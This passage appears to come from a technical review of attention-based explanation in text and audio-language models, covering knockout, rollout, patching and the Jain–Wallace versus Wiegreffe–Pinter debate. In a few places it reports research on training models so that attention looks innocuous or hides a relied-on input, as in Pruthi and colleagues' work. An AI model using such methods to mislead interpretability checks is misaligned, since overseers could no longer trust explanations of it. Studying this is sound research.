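A recurrent encoder carries information about each word into the states of neighbouring words, as in the earlier example of "no smoking". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify a person's gender from the pronouns in a biography, penalised them for attending to the pronouns, and then set any remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. A model with a bidirectional LSTM still got over 99% of the biographies right because the neighbouring states contained the information, while a model without recurrence got only about 50% right.

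If a scorer has separate encoders for text and audio, this mixing obscures which word mattered but doesn't move information between modalities. Cross-attention does, as in the speaking-test grader whose pooling weights all fall on words. It lets each word attend to the audio frames and adds the result to the word's state:

h′ₜ = hₜ + Σⱼ βₜⱼ vⱼ

Here hₜ is the state of word t, vⱼ is the value vector of audio frame j, and βₜⱼ is the attention weight from word t to frame j. Suppose a later step pools the words into one vector, and the original word states add 0.5 to the mark while the audio information mixed into them adds 1.5. Text positions then receive 100% of the pooling weight, although audio supplies 75% of the total contribution.

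Transformers mix information from different positions in every layer. Brunner and colleagues measured this in BERT by calculating how strongly each input token affects each hidden vector. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than the original one in 30% of cases. Yet a linear mapping could identify the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors. A vector can therefore be recognisable as a particular word even when most of the influence on it came from other tokens.

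### What a transcript reveals about the voice

*Read to Hear* (Chen, Ma and Hirschberg, 2025) describes a learner who had to say "his head hurts even worse", which the speech recogniser transcribed as "his hand hands very well". A reader who sees only that transcript can guess that the pronunciation was poor.

Researchers tested how much a transcript reveals about pronunciation by asking language models to score pronunciation from the transcript alone. On 50 clips of free speech, the scores correlated with human ratings of accuracy at 0.404 when the transcripts came from a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and at 0.556 when they came from the smallest version. On 2,500 read sentences, the correlations were 0.313 and 0.409 respectively. The weaker recogniser's transcripts were more useful because it made more errors when the pronunciation was poor. The stronger one is better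 at turning unclear speech into a plausible sentence, which hides the mispronunciation.

Recognition errors also depend on the speaker's proficiency. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025) found that a small version of Whisper made nearly 17 errors per 100 words for A2 speakers in the Speak & Improve corpus and fewer than 8 for C1 speakers. Just over half of all errors were inserted or missing words, which the paper links to hesitations, pauses and fillers. A transcript can therefore contain traces of the speaker's fluency as well as pronunciation.

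The amount of acoustic information in a transcript therefore depends on the recogniser. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on learners' speech in the usual way, the overall error rate fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, but A2 speakers' error rate rose by about a fifth. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) warns that some recognisers may instead remove evidence by replacing what a learner said with the form the learner presumably intended. A scorer could give transcripts from two recognisers the same attention but get much more information about pronunciation from one than from the other.

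### An answer that attends only to the prompt

Audio can determine a model's answer even if the answer position never attends to the audio, as an invented two-layer model shows. The sequence has two audio frames, two prompt tokens and an answer position. Each position holds one number, to which attention adds a weighted sum of the numbers at the attended positions. The prompt is the same for every candidate, and the numbers at its tokens start at zero.

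| Position | Starting number | Attends to in layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio frame 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Audio frame 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Prompt token 1 | 0 | Frame 1 (0.5), frame 2 (0.5) | 3.0 |
| Prompt token 2 | 0 | Frame 1 (0.8), frame 2 (0.2) | 3.6 |
| Answer | 0 | Prompt token 1 (0.6), prompt token 2 (0.4) | 0 |

The table omits the audio frames' own updates because no later step uses them. In layer 2, the answer position attends to the prompt tokens with the same weights as before, and the mark is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 3.24.

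The answer position gives text 100% of its attention in both layers, but the mark is a weighted average of the two audio frames, 0.62 × 4 + 0.38 × 2 = 3.24. Halving the audio numbers lowers the mark to 1.62, and replacing them with zeros lowers it to zero. The prompt can still affect the mark, since a different wording might change the weights, but every difference between candidates comes from the audio.

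### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original input. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages each layer's weights over the heads to get a matrix W, adds the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

I is the identity matrix, which gives each position a weight of one on itself. Multiplying the matrices of two layers multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the final position, then adds up the results for all routes.

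In the two-layer example, rollout assigns 25% to the audio, 50% to the prompt and 25% to the answer position. Unlike the raw weights, it detects the audio's contribution, and it correctly divides the audio's share between the two frames, at 62 to 38. But it underestimates that share because it counts the prompt tokens' starting values as contributions, even though those values are zero.

The result also depends on the assumption that half of each vector comes from attention. If that fraction is r, the audio's share in this example is r². With the 18.8% average that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, that share would fall to 3.5%, even though the mark would depend on the audio just as much.

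Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the final position and each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the maximum is 0.45 for the first audio frame and 0.35 for the second. Adding these would overstate the total for audio, because both flows use the same pipes through the prompt, and at most 0.50 can reach the two frames together. To get a figure for each modality, a researcher has to treat all of that modality's tokens as one destination.

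Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the size of this effect had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The correlation with raw attention in the first layer was 0.69, which suggests that most of the problem comes from mixing in later layers. On a larger model that classifies film reviews, all three methods correlated only weakly with a gradient-based measure of importance, at between 0.09 and 0.14.

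Both of Abnar and Zuidema's methods use only attention weights, so they ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. They also give the same result whichever answer the researcher wants to explain. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds gradients so that the result depends on the answer. That paper also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and judged them only by scores from the same network.

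In audio-language models, early tokens are visible to more positions than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will favour these early tokens unless the researcher corrects for this. If the recording comes before the question, the bias could inflate the audio's share.

### Blocking the routes in audio-language models

Attention knockout is a more direct way to find a route, because it blocks the route and measures how much worse the model does. The researcher stops chosen positions from attending to chosen others, using the same kind of mask as for padding. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) extended the method from text-only to multimodal models. In another early experiment, *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still described images with an F1 score of 0.4 when the words it generated could not attend to the image, but it failed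 completely when the words of the prompt could not attend to the image.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, applied knockout to four audio-language models: Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni. They blocked three routes separately:

- from the audio to the prompt
- from the audio directly to the answer
- from the prompt to the answer

Each knockout covered five consecutive layers, and this window was moved through the whole model. The effect was measured as the increase in word errors when the models transcribed recordings of read speech, and as the drop in accuracy when they answered multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds.

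For transcription, Zhang and colleagues generally found the largest drop in performance when they blocked the direct route from audio to answer. For question answering, blocking either the audio-to-prompt route or the prompt-to-answer route usually reduced accuracy more than blocking the direct route. The audio-to-prompt route tended to matter in earlier layers and the prompt-to-answer route in later ones, as in the two-layer example. The paper plots these effects without giving numerical values, so it supports a ranking of the routes within each task but not a precise ratio between them. The results also varied between models. In Step-Audio-R1, for instance, blocking the prompt-to-answer route had a pronounced effect on transcription too.

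In a related experiment from the same paper, Zhang and colleagues joined two clips into one recording. The models either transcribed it or answered questions about what each clip contained, the order of the contents, and where a given sound occurred. The table shows word errors for speech and accuracy for music genres. The last column shows the best-layer accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to identify each clip's genre from the average hidden state of the prompt tokens.

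| Model | Word errors, one clip | Word errors, two clips | Genre questions, one clip | Genre questions, two clips | Probe, two clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 1.68% | 1.86% | 93.83% | 35.33% | 90.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 3.19% | 4.49% | 85.17% | 45.00% | 80.1% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 2.21% | 3.13% | 87.83% | 40.00% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.43% | 1.53% | 96.00% | 82.67% | 79.6% |

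Transcription barely suffered, but three of the four models lost around half their accuracy on the questions. Part of that loss may be because questions about two clips are harder than questions about one. The probe gives stronger evidence that Audio-Flamingo-Next often failed to use information that had reached its prompt tokens. It identified 90% of the genres from those tokens, so it would get both clips right about 81% of the time if its errors on them were independent. For Step-Audio-R1 the same calculation gives 45%, close to the model's own accuracy of 40%, so the information may have been missing or hard to extract.

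Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the indirect route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where the token that produces the answer attends mostly to language tokens through most of the network. Knockouts showed that information from sound and video passes into the question tokens in the middle layers and from there to the answer, and that neither flows directly to the answer. The test included questions about what someone had said, but the model had to choose a letter rather than write a transcript, so the form of the answer may affect the route as much as the content does. Giving a mark in response to instructions is closer to question answering than to transcription, although none of these experiments tested a grader.

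### Alternative routes and restored states

A knockout can mislead if the model has another way to get the information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared knockout with patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a run on a different image. If the answer changes to match the other image, the patched-in states determined the answer.

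Salazar and colleagues patched the text tokens in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's answers then followed the text tokens rather than the image tokens for 98% of questions about the relative position of two shapes, but for none of the questions about what an object was. For questions about where an object was, the model used the direct route from the image tokens when the images were simple drawings, but 89.9% of its answers followed the text tokens when they were photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the route through the text tokens. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model could switch to the text route and keep its accuracy.

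Blocking the direct route from the audio to the prediction had a small effect in question answering, but the models might normally use that route and have switched to the routes through the prompt when it was blocked. Blocking the routes through the prompt had a larger effect. This result is more informative because it shows that direct access to the audio could not fully make up for the loss.

There is also evidence from audio models that avoids blocking anything. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced the recording with silence and then restored the hidden states that the text tokens had had with the real audio. They measured the result as:

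recovery rate = (P_restored − P_silent) / (P_real − P_silent)

P is the probability of the correct answer in each run. A rate near 1 means the text tokens alone held enough information to recover the answer, even though the audio tokens contained only silence. In two Qwen audio models, the rate came near 1 only in the last third of the network, around layers 18 to 31. In the two DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it peaked earlier than in the Qwen or DeSTA models.

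When Chen, Huang and Lee restored one token at a time, the last token before the answer had the largest effect. This is partly expected, because the model computes the answer from that token. The tokens naming the possible answers, such as "male" and "female", also had an effect in the middle layers, so information from the recording had reached them.

### What training changes

The answer options are also central to Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on 19,480 multiple-choice questions chosen to require the audio. Before and after training, they tested each model with the right recording, with silence, and with a recording from another question:

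sensitivity to audio = accuracy with the right audio − average accuracy with silent and mismatched audio

The table shows accuracy before and after training on four benchmarks, and the change in sensitivity in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-Audio accuracy | Change in sensitivity | Qwen2.5-Omni accuracy | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADQA-Bench | 36.9% → 51.1% | +9.3 | 41.9% → 54.4% | +4.5 |
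| MMAR | 41.2% → 52.5% | +6.9 | 53.7% → 65.7% | +6.7 |
| MMSU | 47.3% → 58.8% | +6.8 | 54.1% → 64.9% | +6.0 |
| MMAU | 59.7% → 58.6% | −9.1 | 77.0% → 63.5% | −7.1 |

Sensitivity rose on the three benchmarks where accuracy improved and fell on the one where it didn't. Cho and colleagues then used knockout on those three. Stopping the options from attending to the audio did the most harm around layers 8–12 in Qwen2-Audio and 10–16 in Qwen2.5-Omni, both before and after training. Stopping the answer position from attending to the options had little effect before training, but after training it clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer, mainly around layers 18–22 in Qwen2-Audio and 20–27 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

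So audio information was already reaching the options, and training mostly increased how much the options affected the answer. The route from the options to the answer runs between text positions, so an attention share would count all its weight as text, even though the model had become more dependent on the recording.

These layer ranges do not necessarily contradict Chen, Huang and Lee's finding that Qwen models combine audio and text late, because the two methods measure different things. A knockout has an effect at any layer where the option tokens receive audio information that the model later uses. Restoring a layer works only once the text tokens contain nearly all the information needed for the answer, which could be many layers later.

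### Prosody that reaches the model but not the answer

Information can also reach the relevant position but have little effect on the answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested this with prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech). They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words, where only the voice showed whether a sentence was a question or a statement, or which emotion the speaker expressed.

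They compared each model's answers under three conditions: a transcript alone, the audio, and a transcript with a written description of the prosody. From the recall in each condition (the proportion of clips of a given class that the model labelled correctly), they calculated how much of the possible improvement the audio provided:

recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with description − transcript alone)

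| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded (in its training data) | 59% |

In seven of the eleven cases, Peng and Nuchged could read the correct category from the hidden state at the answer position, but the model used that information only partly or not at all. In the most extreme case, a linear probe perfectly separated DeSTA2.5-Audio's hidden states for questions and statements, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) also finds that audio-language models encode how something was said but often don't use it.

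The other four cases had different causes. Phi-4's audio encoder lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language model, Qwen2.5-Omni represented emotion only weakly on the VESUS recordings, and Audio-Flamingo-3 used nearly all of the emotional information on CREMA-D. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 to grade speech, but these results don't show that their grader ignores prosody. Phi-4's encoder preserved the difference between questions and statements, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model uses the voice.

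Peng and Nuchged changed the hidden states directly to check that they could affect the answers. They took the average difference between the states for angry and neutral clips and added a multiple of it at the answer position in Qwen2.5-Omni. The model then labelled 100% of the angry clips as angry, up from 37%. However, a large enough change of this kind also made models mislabel some clips from the opposite class. The answer can therefore depend on that part of the hidden state, but the change biased the model towards one answer and did not restore its ability to tell the voices apart.

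## The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began testing attention weights as explanations in 2019, using models that process only text. Papers on multimodal models still cite those tests on both sides of the argument. But the tests were about which words in a text mattered, so not every result applies to claims about how much text matters relative to audio.

### Three tests by Jain and Wallace

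Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace trained models on three kinds of task. Some models sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or hospital notes with and without a diagnosis of diabetes. Others answered questions about a passage or judged how one sentence relates to another. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM. For comparison, they also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so a word's state contains no information about its neighbours.

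The first test compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings. One came from gradients, which show how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other came from leaving out one word at a time and measuring the change in the output. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

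A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.4, the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order. The table gives the range of average correlations with attention across datasets and classes.

| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Leaving words out, LSTM | Gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.08–0.47 | 0.05–0.44 | 0.65–0.81 |
| Question answering | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.48–0.84 |
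| Relation between sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the LSTM, the two other measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Attention agreed with them more closely in the simple encoder, but this is partly a result of the model's structure. A word in that model can affect the output only through its own state, which the model multiplies by the attention weight, so the weight is a factor in the gradient. In an LSTM, a word also affects the output through its neighbours' states, which have their own weights.

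In the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times for each text, without changing the hidden states, and recorded the median change in the output. That change was often small even when one word had held most of the weight.

The third test searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model gave the word "waste" a high weight. Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006.

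The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the attention weights for those notes did change the prediction, probably because a few words in them are very strong evidence of diabetes.

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations. They also acknowledged two weaknesses in their argument: the trained attention module might never produce the alternative weights, and a prediction might have more than one good explanation.

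### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on those two weaknesses. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but the shuffled and searched weights were not computed by any model, and the search treated each text separately. The search was also easy, because a two-class classifier reduces a film review of about 179 words to one number, and many different weightings will produce the same number.

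They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification datasets, using the same kind of LSTM. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. IMDb and SST contain film reviews. The "simple model" processes each word separately, and three of its four versions must use weights supplied from outside the model.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDb | SST | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
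|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 | – | – |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 | – | – |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 | – | – |
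| Simple model, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 | – | – |

The first two rows show how much each task depends on attention. Equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, so shuffling unsurprisingly made little difference there. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

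Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random seeds. The attention weights hardly varied on SST, but they varied a lot on hospital notes without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable. The variation is also a reason not to treat a single trained model's weights as a fact about the task.

On all four datasets, the simpler model did better with the LSTM's frozen attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This shows that the LSTM's weights mark informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. An LSTM could collect the information it needs in its state at a full stop and attend to that state. Its weights would then accurately reflect what it did, but they would be useless to a simpler model that sees only the full stop at that position.

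**A trained adversary.** Instead of searching text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose attention differed from the original by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69. The adversaries' predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 to 0.036, and their F1 scores were about the same. On IMDb, even an adversary with an attention difference of 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905. On Diabetes, which was harder, a difference of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. The text-by-text search had suggested that attention could vary much more freely than this, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call a considerable exaggeration.

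They then used the adversaries' weights in the simple model (last row of the table). On both film review datasets, these weights performed much worse than equal weights, which they take as evidence that the adversaries had lost some understanding of the data. But the IMDb adversary still classified reviews as well as the original model. Its weights failed only in a model where words can't share information, so this result, too, is better evidence of which words are informative than of how an LSTM uses them.

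### Which claims survive

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the paper's low correlations between attention and gradients convincing and don't contest them, but it is less clear what the correlations prove. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a later objection by Neely and colleagues that agreement between methods is not a proper test, because it assumes that one of them is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of methods. A low τ therefore shows that attention and gradients can't both be right about the ranking, but not which is wrong.

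The trained adversaries also confirm that very different weights can support the same predictions, though only for LSTMs on some datasets. They are better evidence than the original search because each is a complete working model. Researchers can also train a model so that its weights look innocuous while its predictions depend on other inputs.

The general conclusion about standard attention modules is too broad. It rests partly on datasets where attention wasn't needed, and the results for the simple encoder were much better. The experiments support the narrower claim that attention weights alone don't establish which words were responsible for a recurrent text classifier's prediction.

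### Removing the highest-weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether attention weights indicate which hidden states matter to the layers after attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models predicted review ratings or question topics from five or ten possible answers.

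The first experiment used models that attend over whole sentences, and compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing another at random. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect on the output. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though most of the texts had ten sentences or fewer.

A short calculation shows how a heavily weighted item can be dispensable. In a linear scorer, let y be the mark and yₜ the mark that position t would produce with all the attention. Removing that position and rescaling the other weights changes the mark by

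αₜ / (1 − αₜ) × (y − yₜ)

If yₜ equals y, removing item t changes nothing, however large its weight is. For example, a review with several sentences that all point to the same rating can lose any one of them and still get that rating.

Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention weight generally required fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight required fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test cases. In all 16, it required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

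Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking slightly. In the linear scorer, the gradient with respect to αₜ is u · hₜ, so the product αₜ(u · hₜ) is the position's contribution. The experiment gives some practical support for looking at weights and vectors together.

The results again depended heavily on the encoder. Without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better. With a recurrent encoder, the model's decision often did not change until most of the items had been removed, presumably because the encoder had spread the evidence over many states.

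### What counts as an explanation

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers use the word for any plausible account of a decision. On that definition, a second account does not discredit the first, and the right test would be to ask people whether they find the account plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights are a real problem if an explanation has to be faithful. When a model can support several different sets of attention weights for the same prediction, the weights do not reveal how it uses its inputs.

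The idea of a sufficient explanation falls between these positions. If a review contains both "boring" and "waste", and either would be enough to make the model call it negative, a heat map that highlights only "waste" is incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace accept that some people would find this reasonable, although they think a model should highlight every plausible explanation.

An attention share can't be defended as one good account among several, as a heat map can, because it is used to rank the modalities. Saying that text was more important than audio because it received 85% of the attention rules out the opposite ranking. If the same predictions are equally compatible with 15% for text, the 85% figure can't support that claim.

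*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how a stated set of interventions changes the output, and the model's training must have covered interventions of that kind. The shuffling test fails the second condition because an ordinary LSTM is not trained with shuffled attention weights. Replacing a candidate's voice with white noise fails it too, unless the designers also trained the scorer on answers with missing or corrupted audio.

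Bastings and Filippova describe a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues. If explanations have to be causal, attention by definition can't be an explanation, because nobody can change the attention in a deep network while keeping every other variable the same. The same argument would rule out many other internal explanations, so it gives no reason to single out attention.

### The case for saliency methods

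Bastings and Filippova think that most papers in the dispute leave out what the explanation is for and who will use it. The unstated goal is usually to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, and the user is a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. For this goal and user, they prefer saliency methods such as gradient × input, which were designed for this purpose. Convenience does not justify using attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

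One method they describe, integrated gradients, deals with the problem that gradients can be close to zero when a model is already confident. It averages the gradient over m steps between a neutral baseline b and the actual input x:

saliency of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ

A text-and-audio model needs a baseline for each modality. The text baseline might be a mask token, and the audio baseline might be silence, background noise or an average voice. Different baselines can give different splits between text and audio, so researchers also need to explain how they obtained a saliency percentage.

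Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that a list with one number per input can't show how inputs work together. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known 2018 test on image classifiers, in which researchers randomised the model's parameters or trained it on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods they tested fully passed, while the others produced similar-looking maps whether or not the model had learned anything.

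Saliency methods address the right question, but they need testing as much as attention does. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores combining attention with gradients generally do better than either alone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues expect the dispute over attention to continue, mainly because researchers have not agreed on criteria for judging explanations.

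Whether attention explains a model's output may also depend on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, who object that text classification is a poor test because attention matters little there. Forcing equal weights on a translation model makes it much worse, whereas even random weights barely affect a text classifier. A speech scorer that gives a whole answer a single mark is more like the classifier.

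### Whether heat maps help people

Neither side in 2019 tested explanations on users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, did so with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. All the groups saw an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heat maps, made by a different method for each group. Three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none. The participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

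The heat maps made no significant difference compared with no explanation. People did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes that would have led to a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings were 1.5 to 2.1 for the heat maps and 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. The heat maps also didn't help people tell a more reliable classifier from a less reliable one.

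The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network, and the heat maps came from saliency and related methods, including a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bastings and Filippova discuss as an alternative to attention. Despite the paper's title, the results are therefore not evidence about learned attention weights. They count against showing heat maps to non-experts, whatever method produced the maps. They don't contradict Bastings and Filippova, whose argument was about developers.

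In a study by Strout and colleagues, people finished a task faster with highlights from supervised attention than with random highlights or those from unsupervised attention. But an explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example.

### Newer tests on language models

The models of 2019 had one attention layer to examine. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attention from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with other methods. They used each method's scores to set the probability of keeping each input token. They then measured sufficiency, which is high if the output stays the same when the important tokens are kept, and comprehensiveness, which is high if the output changes when those tokens are removed.

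In an earlier version of these tests, methods with higher average scores kept more of the text, which inflated their results. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17, and random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.052. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. The table shows averages over five datasets after this correction, with one figure for each of the two models.

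| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

Attention was nearly as good as input × gradient on sufficiency and clearly better than random scores. On comprehensiveness, it was no better than random overall. This fits the idea that attention can identify tokens that are enough for a prediction while missing others the model also uses. That weakness may matter less for a heat map than for a percentage split between modalities, which is supposed to account for everything the model uses.

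In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. Other experiments suggested that these tokens were useful for keeping track of context. The change raised average attention on them by 16% and 24% in the two models for which the paper gives figures. Two of the four models showed no significant improvement. A third improved at short distances but got worse at long ones, and the fourth seemed to get worse, though on only two runs.

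This suggests that more attention to a useful token doesn't necessarily make it more useful. But the test is fairly weak. The attention on a token five positions back rose only from about 1.1% to 1.3% or 1.4%, and Dangal and Shakya didn't check whether the change held at longer distances. None of the models had more than 3.5 billion parameters.

They also argue that how quickly attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their strongest comparison doesn't support this. Attention faded faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA was also worse at retrieving a fact from 80 tokens back (58.5% compared with 84.0%), as one would expect if fading attention did harm retrieval.

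### Applying the tests to text and audio

Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests apply almost unchanged to text-and-audio models. The first is to train a speech scorer with equal weights on all positions and see whether its marks become less accurate. If they don't, the learned split adds nothing to performance, and there is little reason to interpret it. This test would be especially useful for the speaking-test scorer, whose 85% was so close to the share that equal weights would give. The second test, retraining with different random seeds, is equally simple and would show whether the text share is stable.

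Researchers can also apply Serrano and Smith's removal test to a whole modality by setting all its attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. This can't remove audio information that is already in the word representations, so experiments on multimodal models usually alter the input instead.

The correlation test needs a different design here because each answer has only two modalities to rank, so τ within an answer can only be 1 or −1. It makes more sense to test across answers whether the scorer depends more on the audio when audio has a larger share of the attention. A scorer could pass this test even if the shares were far too low on average, because a correlation does not depend on their overall level.

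The shuffling test doesn't carry over to modality shares. Shuffling the weights across all positions moves the text share, on average, to its uniform baseline. In the speaking-test scorer, this would scramble the attention within the answer but barely change the text share. Shuffling the weights separately within the words and within the audio frames wouldn't change the share at all.

For the same reason, the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found don't show that a modality split is arbitrary. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" changes the heat map a lot, but all of the weight is still on text. Showing that the split is arbitrary would require finding alternative weights that divide attention differently between text and audio, and whether that is possible depends on the values in each modality.

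In the three-position scorer, for example, putting all the attention on one position would give a mark of 0.9 for the first word, 0.7 for the second and 4 for the audio frame. The actual mark is 1.13, with 91% of the weight on text. If we change the weights but keep the vectors and the mark fixed, the text share can only range from 87% to 93%. Adding a second audio frame that would give a mark of 0 by itself widens that range to 0% to 93%. Real recordings have many frames with different values, so a search would probably find a wide range of text shares.

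That search would be open to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that no trained model produced the weights. The better test is again a trained adversary. A second scorer would learn to reproduce the first one's marks while keeping its text share near a chosen target:

loss = (difference in marks)² + λ × (text share − target)²

If it succeeded at a target of 15% on new answers, a scorer could give those marks without the original 85%. The 85% could still describe how the original scorer allocated its attention.

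The frozen-weights test applies only partly to text-and-audio models. A researcher could impose the scorer's split between text and audio on a simpler model and compare it with an even split. But if the split is the same for every answer, the simpler model can cancel it by rescaling its vectors, so the two versions could perform equally well whatever the split means. The test could be informative only about how the split varies between answers.

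### The criticism extended to multimodal models

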